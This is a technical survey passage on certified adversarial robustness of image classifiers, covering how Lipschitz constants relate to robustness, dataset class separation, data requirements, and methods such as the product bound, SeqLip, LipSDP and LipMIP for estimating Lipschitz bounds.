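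These networks still do well on the normal test set, which suggests that they rely on features that survive large changes and happen to predict the label there. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and it is robust at a radius of 0.4, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. MNIST digits are also tidy and centred, so the dataset doesn't reveal the mistake. Training on shifted and rotated digits helped somewhat, but networks trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

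A different measure of distance could in principle solve the problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could label every image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

For colour photographs, researchers usually allow much smaller changes, but even these sometimes change the correct label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that a leading robust network got wrong under AutoAttack. Using human volunteers and GPT-4, it judged 727 of the altered images, more than a quarter, invalid as tests. It estimated that people average about 90% accuracy under attack, so a network with 100% robust accuracy by the usual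 count would disagree with people on some images.

This may become more common as networks improve. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) argues that attacks on ordinary networks mostly exploit features that have little to do with the true class, while attacks on robust networks have to change features that people also use. According to *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), no method at the time made networks better at detecting changes in the true label without making them less robust to ordinary attacks. The problem is probably small at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, where most Lipschitz certificates apply. An attacker at that radius can change one colour value by 36 brightness steps or all of them by less than one, and it is hard to change an image's true class with such small changes.

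### What a low bound does guarantee

The claim that a small Lipschitz constant makes a network robust becomes true if one adds the margin, the correct label and the attacker's norm. Counting the correctly classified images that have a certificate at ε then gives a bound on robust accuracy, as in *Lipschitz Thinking*. If L is a Lipschitz bound for the logits in ℓ2, then

robust accuracy at ε ≥ the share of test images whose margin is greater than √2 · L · ε

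For ℓ∞ attacks, L must be a Lipschitz bound in the ℓ∞ norm, and a prediction is certified when its margin exceeds 2Lε. Wrong predictions have negative margins, so they are never certified. Rescaling the logits changes the margin and L by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which predictions are certified. The radius ε must still be small enough that no permitted change alters the true label.

For Chiron and colleagues' networks, at ε = 36/255, the margin has to exceed 0.2 if the bound is 1, and 55.9% of the images meet that requirement. If the bound is 4, the margin has to exceed 0.8, yet more of the images (62.1%) meet the requirement. With a bound of 128, the margin has to exceed 25.6, and fewer than 1% of the images have one that large. Yet that network classified 32.8% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, at a radius more than three times as large.

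## Can a network with a very large Lipschitz constant be robust?

Yes, a trivial example being that scaling up a robust network's logits raises its Lipschitz constant without changing any predictions. A network with logits of ordinary size can also be robust despite a large constant, because an attacker who can make only small changes to a photograph may never reach the inputs where the network is steepest.

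### From large norms to wrong predictions

Many attempts to make networks robust start by shrinking the norms of their layers. Liang and Huang spell out the reasoning behind this as a chain:

large layer norms → large global constant → large local constants near the data → changed predictions → low robust accuracy

The last step is true by definition, but each of the others can fail.

A network can have large layer norms but a small global Lipschitz constant, because layers can cancel each other out. Liang and Huang prove this with a ReLU network whose layers multiply each value by its own fixed number. Suppose one layer multiplies two values by 1,000 and 0, and the next multiplies them by 0 and 1,000. Both layers have a norm of 1,000, but the output is always 0, so the network's Lipschitz constant is 0. The constant stays 0 if any other number replaces 1,000.

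That network is useless, but cancellation can also happen in a network that preserves information about its input. If the multipliers are 1,000 and 0.001 in one layer and 0.001 and 1,000 in the next, positive values come out unchanged. The two layers together have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the product of their norms is a million. In practice, Liang and Huang found that adversarially trained networks had layer norms about as large as, or larger than, those of ordinary networks.

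A large global constant doesn't imply large local constants near the data. Suppose images are single numbers, with a truck at 0 and a frog at 1. A network outputs −1 up to 0.499 and +1 from 0.501 onwards, with a straight line in between. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, so dividing the frog's output by the constant certifies a radius of only 0.001. Yet an attacker has to move the frog by 0.5 to change its label. The local constant within 0.499 of the frog is 0, so a certificate based on it covers a radius of 0.499.

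This network is a small version of the ideal classifier that Hein and Andriushchenko described. Its large constant doesn't make it less robust, but it is unnecessary, because a straight line from −1 at the truck to +1 at the frog has the same decision boundary and is just as robust with a constant of 2.

Finally, even a steep slope next to an image need not change the prediction. The function 5.5 + 0.5 · sin(1000x) reaches a slope of 500 in every interval that contains a full wave. But its value stays between 5 and 6, so its sign, and therefore the prediction, never changes.

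### A steep step far from the data

Liang and Huang also prove that a network can have 100% robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. They assume that any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, so that the balls of radius ε around them don't overlap. The classes are numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., and the network has a single output and predicts the class whose number is closest to it.

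The proof first describes a target function and then finds a network that imitates it:

1. On the ball around each image, the target is the number of that image's class. All these balls lie where the pixel values are between 0 and 1.
2. Far from the data, the proof adds two cubes. In one, every pixel value is between 2 and 3, and the target is −1.1. In the other, every pixel value is between u and 4, where u is slightly more than 3, and the target is 0.1.
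3. By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can match such a function as closely as one likes, so some network stays within 0.1 of the target on all the balls and both cubes.

On the balls, an error of 0.1 is too small to change the predicted class, so robust accuracy is 100%. Between the two cubes, the output must rise from at most −1 to at least 0 over an ℓ∞ distance of u − 3. The slope is therefore at least 1,000 if u is 3.001, and at least a million if u is 3.000001.

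The step is at a pixel value of 3, which no photograph has, but it could just as well be inside the valid range, among images of static, because the balls around photographs leave most of that range empty. A global constant computed over only valid images would then be enormous too.

The proof shows only that such networks exist. Ordinary networks are usually steep near photographs as well, which is why tiny changes to an image can fool them. So a large global constant doesn't show that a network is fragile, but it isn't evidence of robustness either.

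### Does accuracy require a steep network?

An accurate network has to give pictures of a frog and a truck different outputs. If the output is +1 for the frog and −1 for the truck, and the pictures are a distance D apart, the network's slope must reach at least 2/D somewhere between them. The decision boundary has to pass between them too, so at least one picture is within D/2 of it. If images from different classes were almost identical, every accurate classifier would be both steep and easy to fool.

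In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close the classes are in four image datasets. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest of these distances. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet photographs into nine classes.

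| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Attack radius ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The distances need to exceed 2ε, because otherwise an attacker could move two images with different labels to the same point. They all do, though the margin for SVHN is fairly small (0.094 against 0.062). For CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.212 means that any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 brightness steps in at least one colour value, while the attacker can change each value by only 8.

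Yang and colleagues had to remove a few images to get these figures. The 0.094 for SVHN excludes three of the 73,257 training images, including a picture that appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures are each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. No classifier can classify both copies of such a picture correctly, even without an attack.

Whether the classes are far enough apart also depends on the radius ε. Tramèr and colleagues allowed changes of 0.4 to MNIST digits, which makes 2ε equal to 0.8. The smallest distance between training digits of different classes is 0.737, so no classifier can be robust on every training digit at that radius.

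### A smooth classifier for separated data

If a dataset is r-separated, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate, robust to any change smaller than r, and smooth. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier based on distances. Let d_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest member of class i, and let the logit for class i be −d_i(x), so that the nearest class wins. The proof takes three steps:

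1. Moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any class by at most t, by the triangle inequality. Every logit is therefore 1-Lipschitz.
2. An image x of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other class. Its margin is therefore at least 2r.
3. If an attacker moves x by less than r, it is still less than r from class y and more than r from every other class. The prediction stays the same.

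Yang and colleagues divide the distances by r, which makes the constant 1/r and the margin at least 2 without changing any predictions. They state the result for local constants, but the first step holds for every x, so the global constant is equally small. Accuracy on separated data therefore doesn't require a network to be steep anywhere.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, had already given a similar construction for two classes. Suppose all pairs of examples with different labels are more than c apart. Their function is 1 at each example of one class and −1 at each example of the other. It goes linearly to 0 at a distance of c/2 from each example and is 0 everywhere else. The function is 2/c-Lipschitz, and its sign stays correct when an example is changed by less than c/2.

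Huster and colleagues also measured distances in ℓ2. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class was at least 4.58 away, so a classifier could be provably robust on those images up to a radius of 2.29, about sixteen times the usual 36/255. They concluded that Lipschitz bounds could in principle give far stronger guarantees than anyone had achieved. They also warned that their function would probably do badly on new images. It outputs 0, which is no prediction, for any image that isn't within c/2 of a known example.

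### Separated samples are not separated classes

The theorem is about all the images that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. With more images, the smallest distance between classes could shrink but not grow. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare, since none turned up between the training and test sets apart from the few noisy images. A classifier that fails on such pairs could therefore still be very accurate.

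Separation in a sample is also easy to achieve. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, the smallest distance between images with different labels fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still twice the required 0.062. The theorem therefore guarantees a smooth, robust classifier even for random labels, much like the network Béthune and colleagues trained on such labels.

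There are better reasons to think that robust classifiers exist for photographs in general. People recognise objects accurately, and changes of 8 brightness steps rarely mislead them. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if each class is concentrated, meaning that most of its images occupy a small part of the space of possible images. It also shows that a robust classifier does exist if the classes are concentrated in regions that don't come within ε of each other. It argues that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet should meet this second condition, since a small change to a picture of a dog is unlikely to produce a picture of a cat.

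Tsipras and colleagues suggested in 2019 that accuracy and robustness might be inherently in conflict, and constructed a dataset on which no classifier could have both. Yang and colleagues answer that the classes in that example overlap, and that the conflict arises only when the attacker can move each feature by at least the distance between the class averages. An attack that large can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other, but attacks on photographs are much smaller.

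A harder problem is that nobody can compute the distance-based classifier, because it needs every possible image of each class. With only the training images, it becomes the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the closest training image. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the nearest-neighbour classifier on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ distances in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, and it misclassified about 82% of the test images. (Their table labels this figure as accuracy, but their text treats it as an error rate, which is also the only reading that makes sense of the 21% for MNIST.) Every test image is at least 0.22 from the training images of other classes, but it can be even further from every training image of its own class.

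Park and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their conclusion that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent in the images, because the failure of one simple method doesn't rule out a better classifier. It does show that knowing only that the classes are separated helps very little in finding one.

Yang and colleagues tried to show that real networks can represent such a classifier by training some with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, this gave 100% accuracy on the test images and 99.99% under attack. Standard networks are therefore large enough to classify these images robustly, but this doesn't show that a network would learn to do so from other images. With adversarial training on the training images alone, accuracy under attack was about 93% on those images but only 44% on the test images.

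Being robust on all possible images may also take a much larger network than being robust on a sample. Liang and Huang's proof does not bound how large their network has to be. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that for some data, even when a flat plane separates the two classes, the size of a ReLU network must grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions for it to be robust on new examples. Fitting the training examples robustly takes far fewer weights.

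### How much data does a robust classifier need?

Even if a robust classifier exists, a training set may not contain enough information to find it. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct a problem where this happens. Each example is a list of d numbers. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1, chosen at random, and a fixed table assigns each combination of them a label, also +1 or −1. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny amount.

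Learning to classify unaltered examples is trivial because the sign of the last number is always the label. But an attacker can set that number to 0 with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to ignore it and look up the other numbers in the table. Such a classifier exists and withstands any change smaller than 1. However, the table can be arbitrary, so the entries in the training set give no information about the rest.

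With 50,000 training examples, Prach and Lampert's construction uses 23 numbers. The table then has about 4.2 million entries, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Any learning algorithm can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all tables, is below 51%. Each additional number doubles the table, so the data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

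Examples with different labels always differ in at least one of the table's inputs, so they are at least 2 apart. By Yang and colleagues' theorem, a smooth classifier that is robust to any change smaller than 1 therefore exists here too, but it can't be learned from a training set of this size.

Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples are enough. If some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of δ, then the nearest-neighbour method reaches 99% robust accuracy at δ/2 with 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples. For CIFAR-10 images and δ = 8/255, this number has more than 4,600 digits. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than the formula allows. From the distances between CIFAR-10 images, they estimate an effective dimension of about 28. Even so, bringing the nearest neighbours to within an ℓ2 distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images.

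These results don't mean that robustness always requires more data. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that when robust and ordinary learning choose from the same class of functions, robust learning needs no more examples in the worst case over all data distributions, up to a constant factor. The paper measures the richness of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of points its functions can label in every possible way. Its method trains many robust classifiers on random halves of the data and combines them by vote.

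The two results are compatible. In Prach and Lampert's problem, an ordinary learner needs only one very simple rule, while a robust learner has to consider every possible table, a class with a VC dimension of about 4.2 million. The robust learner needs more data because its class is richer. How much data robust image recognition needs therefore depends on how complicated the robust rule for photographs is, which no one knows. Hanneke and Shaeiri also point out that robustness requires extra data for some distributions, and that adversarial training in practice does much worse on new images than on its training images.

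Prach and Lampert's experiments suggest that CIFAR-10 shares some features with their constructed problem. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of different sizes, with the same total computation. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy at 36/255 by about five percentage points. More computation on the same data helped much less.

They also looked for faint but useful patterns, like the last number in their construction. To do this, they split the images into 3,072 principal components, directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then kept only some of the components and trained both an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what remained. The accuracies are for test images:

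| Components kept | Share of the variation | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified robust accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network can correctly classify 85% of the images from them alone. The 1-Lipschitz network gets nothing useful from them, because small changes can erase them. The ordinary network still reaches 91% without these components, so they can't explain the whole gap between 94% and 62%.

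Prach and Lampert's results point to poor generalization as the cause of weak certificates, at least for newer designs. Huster and colleagues had instead blamed networks that weren't flexible enough to fit even their training data. After 3,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, one of Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks had almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, but it did much worse on the test images at every radius.

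## How is the Lipschitz constant of a network estimated, and why is it hard?

Every certificate requires a Lipschitz bound, but computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is practical only for very small networks. For larger ones, researchers can calculate an upper bound from the weights, though it can be far too high. They can also search for points where the network is steep, which gives a lower bound that may be too low because the search can miss the steepest point.

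### One slope for each on/off pattern

A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive, in which case it passes the input on, and otherwise it is off and outputs 0. If we fix which neurons are on, the network is linear and its slope is easy to calculate. The slope depends on which neurons are on, and the network's Lipschitz constant is its largest slope over all inputs.

Take the function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network with two hidden neurons. They have four on/off patterns:

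- Only the first neuron is on (x > 0), and the slope is 1.
- Only the second is on (x < 0), and the slope is −1.
- Both are off, which happens only at x = 0.
- Both are on, which never happens.

The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1.

In general, let W₁, ..., W_K be the weight matrices, and let D₁, ..., D_{K−1} be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The Jacobian for that pattern is

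W_K · D_{K−1} · W_{K−1} · … · D₁ · W₁

and the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this product over all the patterns that some input produces. A network with only 60 hidden neurons has 2⁶⁰ patterns, more than a billion billion. Checking them one by one is hopeless, and one also has to work out which of them can occur.

In a region so small that no neuron switches, the local constant is the norm of a single matrix. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that for small enough radii, algorithms can compute local constants to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. The problem gets harder as the region grows and more neurons can switch.

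### Two hardness results

Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can take the two weight matrices of any such ReLU network and a number ℓ, and decide in time polynomial in the network's size whether its global ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is at most ℓ.

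The NP-hardness proof uses a network whose single output is the sum of its hidden neurons. Its gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. If these vectors are linearly independent, every on/off pattern occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of them. Finding that subset is a case of maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

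Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that computing the local Lipschitz constant, unlike many NP-hard problems, has no fast algorithm that comes close to the right answer, at least for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. The result applies to ReLU networks with one output and assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of order d^(1−c) of the true constant, for any constant c > 0. Here d is the size of the network's description, which grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs and neurons, so the factor an algorithm can guarantee must grow almost as fast as d.

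Both results are about the worst case. A fast method may still give a good bound for a particular trained network, but it can't guarantee one for every network.

### Multiplying the layers' norms

The oldest bound, and the one that takes the least computation, is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Szegedy and colleagues used it for AlexNet. If one layer stretches a change by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch it by at most 6. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the bound for a ReLU network is the product of the norms of its weight matrices, ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

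In ℓ∞, a matrix's norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which is trivial to compute. In ℓ2, it is the spectral norm, and the standard way to find it is power iteration. For a matrix M:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Multiply v by M and then by Mᵀ, the transpose of M.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and call it v again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until v stops changing. The length of Mv is then the spectral norm.

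This works because each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the part along the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates. Suppose M has singular values 3 and 1, and v starts with equal parts of both directions. The length of Mv is 2.24 at the start, 2.98 after one round and 2.9998 after two. If the singular values were 3 and 2.99, v would take hundreds of rounds to settle.

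Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a weight matrix M as the length of Mv, where v is a unit vector updated at each step. This length never exceeds the spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. If the iteration stops early, the product of the layers' estimates may be lower than the network's true Lipschitz constant, and robustness certificates based on that product may be invalid.

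A convolutional layer is also a matrix, but usually one too large to write out. Scaman and Virmaux avoid this by computing MᵀMv as the gradient of ½‖Mx‖² at x = v, which any deep learning library can calculate from the layer itself. Their AutoLip algorithm extends the product bound to networks with branches by multiplying the bounds along each branch and adding them where branches meet. A residual block x + g(x), for example, gets a bound of 4 if g has a bound of 3.

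Their paper also gave the sigmoid a Lipschitz constant of 1, which Luo and colleagues corrected to 1/4. A sigmoid network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so the correction lowers its product bound by a factor of 4⁴ = 256.

### Functions that the product bound rules out

The network that computes |x| has weights W₁ = (1, −1), written as a column, and W₂ = (1, 1), written as a row. Their operator norms are both √2 in ℓ2, and 1 and 2 respectively in ℓ∞. The product bound is therefore 2 in both cases, twice the true constant.

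One might hope that some other ReLU network computes |x| with a lower product. Huster and colleagues proved that in ℓ∞ none does, however wide or deep it is. Their proof follows the network's output along a straight line through the space of inputs, moving at speed 1 in ℓ∞. They add up every change in the output's slope along the line, plus the absolute slopes at its two far ends, and call the total the intrinsic variability. For a network whose product bound is k, it is at most 2k:

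1. Along the line, each input value has a constant slope of at most 1. Its slope never changes, so its variability is at most 1 + 1 = 2.
2. A weight matrix forms weighted sums. The variability of a sum is at most the largest variability among its terms times the sum of the absolute weights, which is at most the matrix's ℓ∞ norm.
3. A ReLU never increases the variability.

After the last layer, the variability is therefore at most 2 times the product of the norms.

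For |x|, the slope changes by 2 at x = 0 and has size 1 at both ends, so the variability is 4 and the product bound k must be at least 2. More bends raise this minimum. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and ten turns has a variability of 22, so any ReLU network that computes it has a product bound of at least 11, though the function's Lipschitz constant is still 1. The function sin(x) turns infinitely often, so no ReLU network with a finite product bound can approximate it closely everywhere.

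Huster and colleagues extend the theorem to ℓ2 in one line by assuming that a matrix's ℓ2 norm is never larger than its ℓ∞ norm. That is false for the first layer of the |x| network, whose ℓ2 norm is √2 and whose ℓ∞ norm is 1, so their proof holds only for ℓ∞.

Many training methods penalize the product bound to make the network less steep, but the penalty also limits how often the network's slope can change. In experiments on handwritten digits, using networks with 500 hidden neurons, raising the penalty lowered clean accuracy and increased the certified radius only up to a point. The same happened on the training images, so poor generalization doesn't explain it. Adding layers helped only slightly.

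Huster and colleagues also tried a bound for a pair of layers, the largest norm of W₂ · D · W₁ over all on/off patterns D. It gives exactly 1 for |x|. A network trained against this bound learned a function whose variability was more than twice the bound, so no ReLU network with an equally low product bound could have computed it.

Changing the activation function can also tighten the product bound. For example, |x| is the larger of x and −x, so a network can compute it by sorting the two with a GroupSort layer, which gives an ℓ∞ product bound of 1.

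### Cheap improvements on the product

The product bound uses only the fact that ReLU's slope is never larger than 1 in size. But the slope is never negative either, and a method called LipLT, introduced in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, makes use of this. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, explain how. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, so one can split each activation into a linear part and a remainder whose slope is at most 1/2 in size. For a network with one hidden layer, this gives the bound

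½ · ‖W₂W₁‖ + ½ · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖

which is the average of the product bound and the norm of the two matrices multiplied together. It is never worse than the product bound, because ‖W₂W₁‖ is at most ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖. For |x|, W₂W₁ = 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound is 1, the true constant. With one hidden layer, LipLT can at best halve the product bound. For deeper networks, it expands the formula across the layers so that the bound grows more slowly with depth. The calculation needs only matrix norms, so it is cheap enough to use during training.

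SeqLip, from Scaman and Virmaux, takes more work than the product bound but accounts for how consecutive layers align. The product bound is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most ends up as the direction that the next layer stretches most. The two rarely line up in practice, because switching neurons on and off can turn a vector only so far. SeqLip splits the network at its activation layers and gives each one a share of the stretching done by the weight matrices on either side. It then finds the on/off pattern that gives the largest norm for each activation layer separately and multiplies these norms.

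If each layer stretches one direction far more than all others, and these directions are random, SeqLip reduces the bound by a factor of about π for every activation layer. Real networks gain much less. Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per hidden layer, where a fine grid search can find the true constant quite accurately:

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope found by grid search |
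| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

With ten layers, SeqLip lowers the bound by a factor of 8, while the ideal factor is π⁹, or almost 30,000. The bound is still about 144 times the steepest slope.

SeqLip is also guaranteed to be an upper bound only if it finds the best pattern for each activation layer. It can try every pattern for layers of up to about 20 neurons. For larger layers, it uses a greedy search that may miss the best pattern and so return a number below the true constant. On small networks, the greedy version came within 1% of the exact one, but nobody can check this on large networks such as AlexNet.

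### LipSDP

LipSDP, from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, considers all the layers at once. It replaces each neuron with an inequality that the neuron always satisfies. Suppose a neuron's input changes by Δv and its output by Δa. ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so Δa has the same sign as Δv and is no larger, which means that

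Δa · (Δv − Δa) ≥ 0

Now let the network's input change by Δx and its output by Δy. LipSDP looks for the smallest L for which there are weights λᵢ ≥ 0, one per neuron, such that

L² · ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 2 · Σ λᵢ · Δaᵢ · (Δvᵢ − Δaᵢ)

holds for all values of Δx and the Δaᵢ. For real neurons the right side is never negative, so ‖Δy‖ is at most L · ‖Δx‖ and L is a Lipschitz bound. Finding the smallest L is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Solvers can find its global optimum.

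For |x|, take L = 1 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. The two neurons' inputs change by Δx and −Δx, and the output changes by Δa₁ + Δa₂. Subtracting the right side of the inequality from the left leaves (Δx − Δa₁ + Δa₂)². A square is never negative, so LipSDP proves that the constant is at most 1.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer has one weight per layer, LipSDP-Neuron has one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds one for every pair of neurons. More weights give a tighter bound but take more computation.

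However, LipSDP-Network is wrong, because it can accept a bound below the true Lipschitz constant. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) built a network of two tanh neurons that closely follows a cosine curve, so its Lipschitz constant is close to 1. LipSDP-Network accepts any positive L as an upper bound on that constant.

The mistake is the assumption that if one neuron's input rises more than another's, the first neuron's output must rise at least as much. Suppose one ReLU neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 while another's rises from 0 to 1. The first input rises by more, but the first output stays at 0 while the second rises by 1.

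The other two versions don't compare neurons in this way and remain valid. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that their tightest version's bounds almost matched a simple lower bound. Since that version can return numbers below the true constant, the close match isn't evidence that LipSDP is accurate.

The main limitation of the valid versions is that they scale poorly to large networks. According to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025), the computation needed to solve the program grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons takes about eight times as much computation. Most of LipSDP's large matrix is zeros, because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses this sparsity to break the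 problem into smaller ones. The resulting method, Chordal-LipSDP, was much faster than LipSDP, especially on deep networks, and just as accurate.

Splitting the problem further loses accuracy. ul Abdeen and colleagues show that if each layer gets its own independent program, the best solution for each program is the square of that layer's spectral norm, so the result is the product bound. LipSDP improves on that bound only because it considers layers together.

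To train large networks, they instead check the matrix inequalities only on small random subspaces, which lets them run the method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An inequality that holds on a subspace can fail outside it, so this check alone doesn't prove a bound. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP generally still scale much less well than the product of norms.

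None of the bounds so far uses the biases, the constants that each neuron adds to its input. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)

which is flat between −1 and 1 and has a slope of 1 everywhere else. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. If we change both biases from −1 to 1, both neurons are on near x = 0 and the slope there is 2. A bound calculated only from the weights has to cover both networks, so for f it can't be lower than 2. Huster and colleagues describe the same weakness in their paired-layer bound, which allows two neurons to be on together even when no input can switch both on.

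### Local bounds and exact values

Bound propagation uses the biases to work out, layer by layer, the range of values that each neuron's input can take in a small region around an image. A neuron is always on in that region if its range is entirely positive, and always off if its range is entirely negative. The remaining neurons could be on or off, and the method assumes the worst case only for those.

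For the function f above, with x between −0.5 and 0.5, both neurons are always off, so the method gives a local constant of 0, which is correct. For x between 0 and 2, the second neuron is always off and the first may be on, so the method gives 1, which is also correct. For x between −2 and 2, either neuron may be on, and the method doesn't account for the fact that they are never on together, so it gives 2, which is too high.

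In a deep network, this happens at every layer, and the uncertainty in each layer widens the ranges in the next. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* describes local bounds of this type, including those from a 2022 method by Shi and colleagues, as uninformative on large domains.

Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, computes the local Lipschitz constant exactly for almost every choice of weights. It writes the network's output and gradient as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron whose state is uncertain gets a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and the solver searches for the combination with the steepest gradient. Bound propagation supplies the ranges that the program needs. LipMIP handles the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms on bounded regions with flat sides, such as ℓ∞ balls.

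LipMIP's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, but stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. LipLP, a much faster variant, also gives an upper bound by letting the on/off variables take any value between 0 and 1.

Jordan and Dimakis used the exact value to measure how far off other methods were. They did this on ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1 for networks with 60 hidden neurons that classify handwritten digits as 1 or 7. They also did it on the whole unit cube for networks with ten inputs and 70 hidden neurons, trained on artificial data. FastLip is a bound propagation method, and CLEVER is a statistical estimate described below.

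| Method | Result | Time (digits) | Error (digits, small balls) | Error (artificial data, whole cube) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steepest of random points | lower bound | 0.3 s | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | 21 s | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 69 s | 0 | 0 |
| LipLP | upper bound | 0.2 s | +39% | +362% |
| FastLip | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 21 s | +114% | +39% |
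| SeqLip | estimate | 0.02 s | +120% | +99% |
| Product of norms | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

LipLP and FastLip are fairly accurate on small balls but inaccurate on the whole cube, where more neurons can switch on or off. LipSDP gives the best upper bound on the cube. LipSDP and SeqLip bound the global constant, so some of their error on small balls arises because their bounds must also hold for inputs outside those balls. LipSDP also works only in ℓ2, and converting its bound to another norm adds error.

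These networks are tiny, and Jordan and Dimakis don't expect LipMIP to work on large image classifiers. They also found that the other methods' errors grew as a network trained, so a method that is accurate on a network with random weights may be much less accurate after training.

Another way to tighten a local bound is to fix one of the two compared points at the original image, since a certificate only compares that image with perturbed versions of it. The anchored Lipschitz constant, as Entesari and colleagues call it, is the smallest L that holds for all pairs containing a given point. For tanh at x = 2, it is below 0.582, while the global constant is 1.

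For networks with smooth activations such as tanh, they also use a bound on the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. Suppose the margin is m, the norm of its gradient at the image is g, and the curvature is at most C. The margin then stays positive for any change shorter than

(√(g² + 2Cm) − g) / C

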